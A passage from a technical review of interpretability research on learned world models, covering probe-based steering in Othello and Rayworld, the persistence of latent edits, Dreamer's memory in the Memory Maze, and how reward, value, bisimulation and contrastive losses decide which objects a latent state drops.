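- **Pseudoinverse injection** uses the linear probe Wz + b. It sets z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe read exactly s*.
- **Gradient steering** uses an MLP probe. It takes 100 small steps, each of which changes z in the direction that most reduces the probe's error against s*, and it repeats the edit at every later layer.
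- **The inverse map** is a separate network that learns to predict z from the simulator's state. It overwrites the latent state at one layer with its prediction for s*.

The probe from the earlier example, ŷ = 5 + 3s₁ + 1.5s₂, shows how the injection works. At the state (0, 1), it gives a ball height of 6.5. To raise this to 8, the method adds (0.4, 0.2) to the state, and the new state (0.4, 1.2) gives 5 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 8. The method guarantees this probe output, but the next frame shows the ball at 8 only if the later layers process the change as a change in height.

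### Readable states that probes could not steer

The table gives the linear probe's score and each method's Edit Index. The probe score is R² in Rayworld and the proportion by which the probe reduces a simple guess's errors in Othello.

| Environment | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
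| Othello, easier placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, easier placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, discs that vanish for several frames | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

Probes could read the state from every model, but steering along the probes worked only under the standard Othello rules. In Othello without flips, a piece's colour depends only on its cell, so a probe can work out the whole board from which cells are occupied, and it scores 1.000 even on an untrained model. The model therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately, and no edit worked.

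In Rayworld, injection made the linear probe read the new position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame stayed close to where it had been. The inverse map did move the disc, so a suitable latent state existed, but editing with the probes didn't reach it. Brodjian and colleagues' explanation is that the model seems to predict by shifting recent frames along and refining the result, without ever computing a disc's coordinates. When they passed the latent states of intermediate layers straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map works by writing a partial picture of the next frame.

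Training the model on a smoother image did not help. In one version, each disc faded towards its edge, so any small movement changed the brightness of every ray it covered. The linear probe scored 0.96 on the trained model and 0.62 on an untrained one, which is good evidence that training made position linearly readable. Injection still gave an index of −0.09.

The best layer for reading wasn't the best for editing either. In standard Othello, the MLP probe's score rose through the network, reaching 0.976 after the last block. The inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth blocks, with indices of +0.57 and +0.81. Early blocks are still computing the board from the moves, and late blocks have already converted it into legal moves. A test at a single layer, such as Zhang's at layer 5 of IRIS, could therefore miss a direction that works at another layer.

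Brodjian and colleagues attribute these differences to what prediction requires. A model needs only the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does, which computational mechanics calls the causal state. Because moves in Othello flip pieces, the board is hard to replace with a simpler summary, but a Rayworld model can predict well from recent frames alone.

They tested this explanation by rendering each frame from a new viewpoint and withholding the viewpoint until the model's latent state was fixed. With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. The gain disappeared when the model had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. With 128 rays, the indices reached only +0.20 and +0.14, well short of success.

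IRIS may be closer to Rayworld than to standard Othello, because most of Breakout's state is visible in each frame and the ball's position could be read almost as well before the transformer as inside it. If so, Zhang's probes could read the ball's position without finding a direction that moves the ball. Only a comparison with the true outcome would settle this.

### What a linear probe shows about the representation

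Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, question an earlier step in the argument. A linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a network with enough random features. In their simulation, a probe on an untrained network with about 100 hidden units recovered a two-dimensional position with an R² near 1. A high score therefore doesn't show whether position accounts for most of the variation in the latent state or only a small part of it.

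To separate these cases, they run the regression backwards and measure how much of the latent state's variance the known quantities predict. In the simulation, the untrained network scored about 0.2. A network trained to report the position scored 0.78, or 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. All three scored nearly perfectly in the usual direction, where the latent state predicts the known quantities.

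The same test separated the two directions in DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. On drawings of people and animals, a linear probe recovered their positions with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the encoder's output, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. The probe's directions still partly worked when the drawing style changed. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions along directions from such encoders to work on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, though they did not test this.

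Brodjian and colleagues' inverse map gives a similar measure, because it also predicts the latent state from known quantities. At the layer where its edits worked best, it explained 34% of the variance in standard Rayworld and 83% in standard Othello, which fits the difference in steering. But it also explained 86% in Othello without flips, where every edit failed. The backward regression can therefore expose a misleading probe score but can't replace an intervention.

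### Whether an edit lasts

A planner needs a corrected state to persist through later predictions. In Rayworld, one edit with the inverse map gave an index of +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 one step later. At each step the transformer processes the original history again, in which the disc is still on its old path, and one altered frame doesn't outweigh it. The edit lasted when Brodjian and colleagues also rewrote the history, by running the disc's motion backwards from its new position and regenerating each earlier frame.

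Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured persistence in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which keeps its history in a transformer. They used the survival game Crafter, the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the platform game CoinRun. Each model predicted four frames unaided, received one edit while it produced the next, and then predicted eight more. A second run with the same actions and random noise received no edit, so any difference between the runs came from the edit.

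As a reference, they replaced an internal activation with the one computed from the real observation. A planner couldn't do this, but this replacement shows how much a good edit can achieve. They also tested ten methods that had to estimate the correction, one of which used a linear probe's pseudoinverse, as Brodjian and colleagues' injection did. The table shows gains in percentage points on each task's own accuracy measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

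| Model and task | Reference, edited frame | Reference, next 8 frames | Probe, edited frame | Probe, next 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | +15.23 | +10.76 | +0.89 | +0.21 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | +5.97 | +9.01 | +0.16 | −0.13 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | +7.62 | +4.14 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | +2.71 | +1.24 | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | +0.52 | +0.92 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
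| DreamerV3, CoinRun | +1.06 | +1.20 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| STORM, Crafter | +8.32 | +3.62 | +2.17 | +2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | +12.05 | +8.90 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| STORM, CoinRun | +6.17 | +3.35 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine cases, so the effect of one correction can last. The probe-based edit did almost nothing outside STORM on Crafter. The best of the ten estimated methods beat the reference only in DreamerV3 on Cartpole, partly because Yao and colleagues had only 15 to 36 events per task to fit these methods on. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on test data than on validation data.

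To trace how an edit persists, they also reset one component to its unedited value a step later. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest generated frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, the edit changed the prior's prediction of z. Resetting the later z did not remove the effect, because the recurrent network had already copied the change into the deterministic state h, but resetting h did. In STORM, both the current latent state and the stored history mattered.

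They originally included Breakout as a task but dropped it because their detector found the ball in 86% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. The STORM checkpoint came from an interrupted training run, so its figure may understate what the model can do.

An edit can last through many steps in a simpler setting. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied two colliding discs using a recurrent model with a 192-number state. For 1,024 training cases, they changed one disc's velocity and recorded how the model's state changed. They then extracted the main directions of these changes and fitted a linear map from the true state and the requested velocity to an edit along those directions. They needed at least four directions to meet their criteria.

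After one such edit, the model ran for 12 steps without further observations. On three newly trained models, the share of test cases that met all criteria ranged from 71% to 100%, and two of the three models passed the 80% threshold both with and without collisions. Random edits of the same size failed on all three. The four directions are only where the edit is applied, and about 98% of its effect had spread to the rest of the state after one step. The setting is also favourable, because the model receives noisy numbers instead of images and its training data included trajectories with the same kind of velocity change.

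The method did not work for position, though it would have passed on accuracy alone. When Liu and Chen shifted a disc by up to 0.2 units, all three development models met the accuracy criteria with the edit, but they also met them with no edit and with a random edit of equal size.

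## Dreamer's recurrent state: maze layout and objects out of view

Almost everything the Atari probes read was on the screen at the time. An agent walking through a building has a harder problem because walls hide most of what it needs to know. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) built the Memory Maze to test whether agents and world models remember what is out of view. They also released recordings with the ground-truth state and defined a standard probe, which they ran on the RSSM from the DreamerV2 agent.

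### The maze and the recordings

The Memory Maze places an agent in a randomly generated maze with coloured objects, which it sees as first-person images of 64 by 64 pixels. The border of the image shows one of the colours. When the agent touches the object of that colour, it earns one point and the border changes to another colour. Walls and objects stay where they are until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path instead of searching again each time. The agent has to work out where it is from its own movements and what it has seen, whereas DMLab, an older set of 3D tasks, has a skyline that reveals the agent's location.

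| | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 × 9 | 15 × 15 |
| Objects | 3 | 6 |
| Rooms | 3–4 | 9 |
| Steps per episode in the game | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Steps per recording | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For each of these two sizes, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes and set aside 1,000 for evaluation. A script steered the agent to randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions, so that its path often looped back to places it had already seen. Each recording contains the images, actions and rewards, along with the wall layout, the agent's position and heading, and the position of every object.

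According to the page for the *memory maze* software package, rewards occur only once or twice per recording. Rewards this rare give a world model very little to learn from, so it has to learn to remember almost entirely by predicting images. A model trained without image reconstruction would need another training signal to learn to remember.

### What the probe receives

The probe's input is the full encoded state, h joined with z. In this version h has 2,048 entries, and z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The probe also receives the agent's true position and heading, because the wall labels use the maze's own coordinates and first-person images alone don't show which corner of the grid the agent started in. A good wall score therefore doesn't show that the state encodes the agent's absolute position.

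One probe predicts whether each grid tile is a wall and is scored by the percentage of tiles it gets right. Another predicts each object's position relative to the agent and is scored by mean squared error. Both scores cover only the second half of each recording, because the agent is still exploring during the first half and no model could have enough information to predict the whole maze.

Both probes are MLPs with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, which is large by the standards of probing. Pasukonis and colleagues tried a linear probe and found it too weak. The geometry suggests why. If the state records an object's position in some fixed frame, the offset from the agent is

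offset = R(θ)(p_object − p_agent),

where R(θ) is a rotation that depends on the heading θ. Computing it means multiplying stored coordinates by the sine and cosine of the heading, and a weighted sum can't multiply one input by another.

A large probe could learn to reconstruct the maze itself from any scrambled record of past images. Two checks on the small maze's walls are evidence against this. Accuracy rose with the number of layers up to four and then barely changed, and a four-layer probe on an untrained RSSM scored only slightly above a constant guess. In the Atari results, by contrast, a probe on an untrained encoder scored three times as high as the majority guess, probably because the answer was already in the frame. Pasukonis and colleagues report no such control for the object probe or for the large maze.

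### Scores with and without memory

The no-memory baseline is a VAE that encodes only the current frame. Its probe still receives the agent's position and heading, so any advantage a recurrent model has over the VAE must come from earlier frames. The supervised model is a recurrent network trained directly on the probe's labels.

| Model | Walls, small | Walls, large | Object error, small | Object error, large |
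|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| VAE, no memory | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, state reset in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| VAE with recurrent network, state carried over | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Supervised | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The wall percentages make the differences between methods look smaller than they are, because many tiles are the same in nearly every maze. In the small maze, which has 81 tiles, a constant guess gets about 16 wrong, the no-memory baseline 13 and the best RSSM 5. In the large maze, which has 225 tiles, they get 49, 48 and 44 wrong.

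The paper gives no unit for the object errors, but they are very probably squared distances measured in tiles. If the agent and an object each stood on a random tile of an n-by-n grid, the mean squared distance between them would be (n² − 1)/3, which is 26.7 for the small maze and 74.7 for the large one. The constant guess has errors close to these values, at 23.9 and 64.8. If the errors are squared tile distances, the best RSSM has a root-mean-square error of 2.5 tiles in the small maze and 5.8 in the large one, compared with 4.1 and 7.5 for the no-memory baseline.

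A mean squared error doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An error of 6.2 could mean that the probe is always about 2.5 tiles off, or that it is exact nine times out of ten and almost 8 tiles off the tenth time, which would be a very different memory for an agent looking for a red ball.

The two RSSM rows differ only in training. Dreamer trains on sequences of 48 steps, or 12 seconds of walking, and originally started each one with an empty recurrent state. In the better version, each sequence starts with the state from the end of the previous one, which is called truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT). Both versions carry their state through all 1,000 steps during evaluation, so the gain from 89.0% to 94.0% comes from training with a state that already contains old information.

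### DreamerV3, a transformer and two state-space models

Deng, Park and Ahn (2023), in *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, repeated the benchmark with an RSSM based on the newer DreamerV3 and compared it with other kinds of recurrent or sequence network. They also carried the state over during training. TSSM-XL replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that keeps a cache of its past activations. S4WM uses S4, a state-space model, which updates a hidden state s by a linear rule at each step:

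sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B uₜ and yₜ = C sₜ + D uₜ

Here u is the input, y the output, and A to D are learned matrices. S4WM stacks several such layers, and the output of the last block serves as h. S5WM has the same overall design but uses S5, a later variant of S4.

The last column of the table gives the mean squared error of image predictions in a separate test in a four-room maze. Each model observed 501 steps and then predicted the images of the next 500 from the actions alone.

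| Model | Probe reads | Walls, small | Walls, large | Object error, small | Object error, large | Image error, four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM (DreamerV3) | h and z | 95.0% | 81.7% | 5.4 | 32.6 | 219.4 |
| TSSM-XL | last output and z | 86.4% | 79.8% | 10.2 | 35.1 | 224.4 |
| S4WM | last output and z | 88.4% | 80.2% | 8.9 | 34.8 | 44.0 |
| S5WM | hidden state s and z | 98.3% | 81.8% | 1.8 | 25.3 | 19.2 |

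DreamerV3's RSSM does slightly better than DreamerV2's throughout. Calculated from its object errors and those of the constant guess, its R² is 0.77 in the small maze and 0.50 in the large one, compared with 0.28 and 0.13 for the no-memory baseline.

S4WM is the odd case. Its probe scores are well below the RSSM's, yet its predicted images of rooms it had left are far more accurate. A model can't draw the right objects in the right rooms hundreds of steps later unless it has remembered them, so the probe must have missed something that S4WM had stored. (The reverse inference would be unsafe. An RSSM's images can go wrong because errors build up over 500 predicted steps, even if its memory was good at the start.)

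Deng and colleagues suspect that the probe was applied to the wrong vector. In an RSSM, h is used to predict what the agent is about to see, and it is also the model's long-term memory, since the next h depends on the current one. In S4WM, the hidden state s carries information forward, and the output h only has to support the current prediction. Objects behind a wall on the far side of the maze don't affect the current image, so training does little to make the model copy information about them from s to h. The same applies to a transformer, whose memory is in its cache.

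Deng and colleagues judged it impractical to probe s directly in S4, where it typically has 64 times as many entries as h. They replaced the S4 layers with S5 layers, whose hidden state is about the size of h, and probed that state. Wall accuracy in the small maze rose from 88.4% to 98.3%, and the object error fell from 8.9 to 1.8.

This change involved a different network as well as a different vector, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the choice of vector. S5WM also predicts images more accurately than S4WM, with an error of 19.2 against 44.0, so it may retain more information. Probing both the output and the hidden state of the same S5 model would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports results only for the hidden state.

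The RSSM results have a similar gap, since both papers probe h and z together and neither reports a score for h alone. In S4WM, the encoder computes z from the current image only, so z can't contain memory. In an RSSM, the posterior also takes h as an input, so z could repeat some of what h has stored. But z is much smaller and is sampled afresh at each step, so h is the likelier place for a map. Yao and colleagues' experiments with edits to DreamerV3 support this, since the effect of an edit disappeared when they reset h but remained when they reset the later z.

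### Why the large maze fails

No model trained without the probe's labels gets more than 82% of the large maze's tiles right, while a constant guess gets 78.3%. The object scores are better, and every recurrent model clearly beats the no-memory baseline. These results probably have several causes.

The supervised model may score lower in the large maze because the recordings are too short for the agent to see all of it. Pasukonis and colleagues scored only the second half of each recording so that a model with perfect memory could reach 100%. The supervised model reaches 99.7% in the small maze but 88.5% in the large one, even though it learns from the correct answers. The large-maze recordings cover a quarter of a normal episode, so the agent may not have visited all nine rooms by step 500, or even by step 1,000, and the model can't remember walls it hasn't seen. The supervised network might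 also be too small or too hard to train, and we can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

A gap of seven percentage points remains between DreamerV3's RSSM and the supervised model. Part of it may come from the 48-step training sequences. Suppose the agent passes a blue ball at step 10 and comes back to it at step 300. If the state no longer encodes the ball, the reconstruction loss at step 300 penalises the mistake, but its gradient can't reach step 10, where the model should have stored the ball's position. Carrying the state over between sequences doesn't change this, because gradients still stop at the start of each sequence. The model is therefore directly trained to remember things for at most 48 steps (12 seconds), and returning to the same place in a larger maze usually takes longer.

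The agents' game scores show the same pattern. With the state carried over, DreamerV2 collected 33.2 objects per episode in the small maze, more than the human player's 26.4 and close to the 34.8 of a program that knows the map. In the large maze it collected 5.6, compared with the human's 67.7. Pasukonis and colleagues then added the object probe's error to the training loss and let it change the RSSM. The score rose to 14.7 in the large maze, and from 21.4 to 37.3 in a 13-by-13 maze. The network could therefore store more about the objects than it had learned to store by predicting images, although 14.7 is still far below the human score.

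IMPALA, an agent without a world model, did worse than Dreamer in the small maze but better in the large one, where it scored 17.7. They suggest that Dreamer may also use up its memory sooner because its training favours keeping everything that appears in the images, whereas IMPALA's favours keeping only what helps it score. This is speculation, and it would explain the game scores better than the probe scores, since the supervised and unsupervised networks in the probing test saw the same images.

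Newer versions of Dreamer have not solved the problem. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024), which introduced a state-space agent called R2I, reports that DreamerV3 does about as well in the Memory Maze as DreamerV2. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured a score of 6.0 for DreamerV3 in the large maze. They also built a two-dimensional version in which the agent sees a small patch of the map from above, which removes most of the visual difficulty. In this version, DreamerV3 scored 121.2 in the 9-by-9 maze, close to the human score of 126.2, but only 46.2 in the 15-by-15 maze, compared with a human score of 201.0. Recognising objects and walls in a 3D view is therefore not the main obstacle.

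Burchi and colleagues improved results by continuing to train part of the world model during each test episode on what the agent had just seen. They kept the image encoder and decoder fixed and updated the agent's policy and the networks that predict how the state changes. In the two-dimensional maze, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0. In the large 3D maze, it raised R2I's score from 42.0 to 54.1, but DreamerV3's only to 7.9. An agent trained this way stores some of its knowledge of the maze in its weights, so a probe that reads only h and z would underestimate what it remembers.

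### Objects that have left the view

Suppose the agent sees a green ball three tiles ahead, turns right and walks two tiles forward. The ball is now three tiles to its left and two behind, and the image shows only a wall. If a probe still gives the ball's position correctly, the information must have come from earlier frames and been adjusted for the agent's movement. With an RSSM, some of that adjustment may happen in the probe, which has access to the agent's position and heading.

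The Memory Maze demonstrates object permanence in this sense, and the evidence for the small maze is good. The RSSM from DreamerV2 has an object error of 6.2, compared with 17.2 for the no-memory baseline. The comparison is indirect, though, because the scores average over all objects at all steps, including objects in view. The recordings contain the data needed to score only the steps at which an object is out of view, grouped by how long ago the agent last saw it. This would show directly how quickly the memory fades.

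It is also an easy form of permanence because the objects in the maze never move, so the last place the agent saw an object is always the right answer. A model that only remembers seeing a green ball there would get the same probe score as one that represents the ball as still existing. Distinguishing the two requires objects that move while hidden. In one version of Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues made discs vanish for 1 to 12 frames. The discs keep moving while hidden, so remembering where one disappeared isn't enough. But the model in that test was a transformer, so its high probe score isn't evidence about Dreamer's h.

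### Velocity and contact

The Memory Maze labels cover only positions, headings and walls. Velocity is a natural next target for probing, because a single image doesn't show it and an RSSM would have to infer it from several frames. Contact between objects is another, since it often lasts for less than a frame.

In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well DreamerV3 predicts a simulated drone's velocity and distance readings. After 64 steps without observations, its mean squared error on velocity was 0.00297, compared with 0.00174 for their modified version. But the drone's velocity is part of the observation, and the model's own decoder, trained together with it, produces the predictions. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts a quantity it has been given, and doesn't show that it can infer velocity from images.

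When Li and colleagues varied how strongly their model damps its recurrent state, the strongest damping gave the smallest error in the latent state but not in the predicted velocity or distances. A state that shrinks towards a constant is easy to predict but holds less information about the drone, so comparing latent states directly, without decoding physical quantities from them, can be misleading.

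*Compact but Moving* (2026) uses a simulator that avoids part of this problem. Two discs collide in a square arena, and a recurrent model receives a disc's position, velocity and identity only while that disc is visible. The model never receives a contact signal. If a probe recovered a collision or a hidden disc's velocity from the model's state, the model would have inferred or remembered that information.

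## Models trained without image reconstruction: which objects they drop

Dreamer learned to remember the Memory Maze almost entirely by reconstructing images. Other world models train without a decoder, using reward, value, actions or their own predicted latent states. None of these signals requires the latent state to describe everything on the screen, so it can leave out an object that doesn't help with the model's predictions.

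### What reward and value leave out

MuZero is the best-known model of this kind. *UniZero* (2024), which proposes a transformer-based alternative, describes it as three networks:

- encoder: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- dynamics: r̂ᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here o is an observation, a an action and k the number of imagined steps. The networks output a predicted reward r̂, a policy p (a probability for each action) and a value v. The training loss is

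Σₖ [ℓ(pᵏ, π) + ℓ(vᵏ, G) + ℓ(r̂ᵏ, r)] + c‖θ‖²

where π is the better policy that MuZero finds by searching ahead, G is an estimate of the total future reward, r is the actual reward, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The image enters only as the encoder's input, and no term checks whether s still describes it. If a vase in the corner never changes the best action, the value or the reward, leaving it out of s costs nothing.

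The loss also doesn't compare sᵏ with the encoding of the real image k steps later, so the two can differ. EfficientZero, a later agent, adds a loss term that trains them to be similar. This gives the model more to learn from than a few numbers per step, but the two can still match perfectly if both omit the vase.

Reward alone is the weakest of these signals. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang et al., 2021) gives the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the pose of the whole body. Value is more informative because it depends on everything that affects later rewards, but agents usually learn it partly from their own earlier estimates, which makes it an unstable training signal.

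These losses let the model drop the vase but don't penalise it for keeping it. An untrained encoder already preserves much of the picture, so some trace of the vase may survive training. A bisimulation loss actively encourages the model to drop the vase, because it pushes the latent states of the two rooms together.

### Bisimulation and the vase

Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. The bisimulation distance turns this into a number:

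d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(P(· | s), P(· | s′))

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s under the agent's policy, P(· | s) is the probability distribution over the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between individual states is d itself, so d appears on both sides of the formula. One can solve for d by setting it to 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The original version takes the largest result over all actions, so it doesn't depend on a policy. Deep Bisimulation for Control, a method from 2021, trains an encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches the bisimulation distance between the situations they describe.

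Take two corridors of three tiles each, identical except that one has a vase on a shelf. The agent walks from tile 1 to tile 3, earns 1 point there, and the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9. Comparing the same tile in both corridors gives:

- tile 3: d = |1 − 1| + 0.9 × 0 = 0
- tile 2: d = |0 − 0| + 0.9 × 0 = 0
- tile 1: d = |0 − 0| + 0.9 × 0 = 0

An encoder that matches these distances exactly gives each tile the same latent state in both corridors. A probe of any depth therefore gets identical input from both and cannot distinguish them. If half the corridors have a vase, its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5. The latent state still encodes the agent's position, because the distance between tiles 1 and 2 of one corridor is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.71.

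If the agent will knock the vase over two steps later and lose a point, the distance between the two corridors becomes 0.9² = 0.81, so the latent states must differ. If the collision is 50 steps away, the distance is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. An object whose effect comes much later therefore has little influence on the encoder, even though it matters to the task.

A probe on a real encoder might score above chance for two reasons. Training only approximates the distances, so a very small difference can remain, and a linear probe with large weights can pick it up. The vase may also be correlated with something that does matter, as the paddle is with the ball in Pong, unless the researcher places vases at random.

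### One value target, one coordinate

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much more of a scene a latent state encodes when the model is trained with a value target. In the test environment, the task depends on a known set of slowly changing coordinates. A fixed function turns them into a 64-by-64 image, which also contains a distractor that varies much more. A linear probe on the image recovers the coordinates with an R² of about 0.85, so if a linear probe fails on the latent state, the model has left them out or encoded them nonlinearly.

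The model is a DreamerV3-style RSSM that reconstructs images. Because the distractor dominates the pixels, reconstruction mostly preserves the distractor. The experiment therefore measures what a task signal adds to the content that reconstruction already captures, and it doesn't test a model without a decoder.

Vakalis let the task's prediction head read only z. When the head could also read the recurrent state h, it used h, and z continued to encode mainly the distractor. The probe was a ridge regression on frozen states. Vakalis counted a coordinate as present if its score was higher, by a set margin, than in models trained with reconstruction only or with shuffled targets.

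In the main comparison, the task had four coordinates and the value target was a single weighted sum of them. The probe recovered the four coordinates from the value model with an R² of 0.10, compared with 0.765 for a model trained to predict all four. From the value model, it recovered the value target with an R² of 0.487. If the four coordinates are independent and equally variable, recovering the weighted sum perfectly would give an average R² of 0.25 across them, and recovering it with an R² of 0.487 would give 0.12. The score of 0.10 is therefore about what one would expect. When the value target was based on the distractor, the probe recovered the distractor from z with an R² of 0.874, so the value head was working.

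The two models in this comparison also differed in how they encoded their targets. To isolate the number of targets, Vakalis varied it while keeping the prediction head the same. Write L for the vector of coordinates and Y = UᵀL for the targets, where each column of U holds the weights of one sum. The number of independent targets, which Vakalis calls the supervision rank, is

r = rank(UᵀΣU),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of L. Suppose the coordinates are the positions of two balls, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). The targets x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ have rank one, because the second adds nothing to the first. The targets x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have rank two, and together they determine both horizontal positions.

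| Independent targets | Coordinates recovered | R² over all four coordinates, value head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

These are averages over three training runs. A separate prediction head gave the same counts with higher R² values. Giving a single target more weight in the loss still added only one coordinate, and shuffling the targets removed the effect. The counts depend somewhat on the threshold. In one run with two targets, a coordinate that no target covered passed some versions of the threshold.

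Every configuration had a loss that was a single number, so a loss of that form doesn't limit a model to one coordinate. The number of independent quantities the model had to predict was what mattered. The 0.10 is therefore not an estimate for MuZero, which predicts a policy, a value and a reward at several future steps. A reward can also depend nonlinearly on several coordinates. If the reward falls with the distance between a ball and a goal, the direction in which the ball's position affects the reward changes from state to state. Vakalis treats the number of constraints from nonlinear rewards as an open measurement problem.

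### When the extra targets are unnecessary

A model doesn't need a separate target for a coordinate that it already learns in another way. Vakalis tested three such cases.

The first is reconstruction. In a control task where every frame clearly shows all four coordinates, models encoded all four whether they were trained with reconstruction only, one value target or the full set of targets. In every paired run, the model with one value target earned at least 90% of the return of the model with the full set. The coordinates were also visible in the earlier testbed, but the distractor crowded them out, so visibility alone doesn't ensure that a model encodes them.

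Recurrence can preserve information about something that appears only briefly. When a cue was visible early in an episode but gone by the time the agent needed it, the recurrent state retained it regardless of the training targets, though less well as the delay grew. This resembles Dreamer's memory for objects behind walls.

In estimation theory, filtering means inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations. For example, friction isn't visible in any single frame, but it can be inferred from how an object slows down over several frames. A model trained without a reward signal learned a fixed hidden parameter of this kind. When Vakalis masked the actions or swapped them between episodes, the probe's score fell to the no-information level.

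Filtering can fail even when the data contain the answer. In another environment, each value of a signal was θ times the previous value plus noise. θ can't be estimated from one value, but a ridge regression on the products of successive values in the model's input recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Probes on the trained model's latent states scored about zero at every layer and time tested. Knowing θ would have reduced the model's prediction loss by only about 0.3%. Adding a head that predicted θ raised the probe's R² to 0.78 in one run. In a second run, the model memorised the training episodes until Vakalis made the new loss term ten times larger. These tests were exploratory and used one environment.

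A model trained without a decoder may still encode a quantity but obtain it differently. Vakalis tested a model that could read a parameter directly from a frame or infer it from the response to known actions. When both sources were available, the model used the frame, even in a setting where removing the frame information raised the loss less than removing the response information. With reconstruction switched off, the model inferred the parameter from the response instead, and its latent state still encoded the parameter with an R² of 0.90. Probe comparisons between models with and without a decoder should therefore include quantities that motion also reveals.

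Results can also differ between training runs. At one setting where the probe was only beginning to detect this inference, 9 of 20 independent runs with the same architecture and data passed the threshold. Probing a single trained model therefore can't establish that its training method drops an object.

### Methods that discard on purpose

Researchers have designed several world models to leave out content that doesn't matter for the task, but the models differ in what counts as irrelevant. The table shows what each training signal favours for three objects, inferred from the losses alone. What a real model keeps also depends on its capacity and starting weights.

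| Training signal | Vase that never matters | Screen showing random flicker | Small ball the agent must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | keep, if it covers enough pixels | keep | easily lost |
| Reward and value | no reason to keep | no reason to keep | keep, once rewards arrive |
| Bisimulation distance | merge the two cases | merge the two cases | keep |
| Contrastive prediction over time | keep | no reason to keep | keep, if its path is predictable |
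| Prediction of the agent's last action | no reason to keep | no reason to keep | keep only when the agent moves it |

The contrastive row comes from Nguyen, Shu and colleagues' *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021). Their encoder uses a contrastive loss like CPC's, with negative examples from other episodes. They prove that if this training succeeds perfectly and the latent state predicts reward perfectly, no further information about the images could help the agent get more reward. The content the encoder discards can't be predicted from the past and doesn't help predict the future.

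The converse of their result doesn't hold, as they point out, because predictable content may still be irrelevant. The vase, for example, is present throughout one episode and absent from another, so it helps the encoder tell episodes apart, much as the clock in Boxing did for the contrastive Atari encoder.

Task Informed Abstractions, the method of Fu and colleagues, sorts the scene into two latent states. A task model holds s⁺ and a distractor model holds s⁻. Each decodes its own image, and a learned mask M combines them:

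ô = ô⁺ ⊙ M + ô⁻ ⊙ (1 − M),

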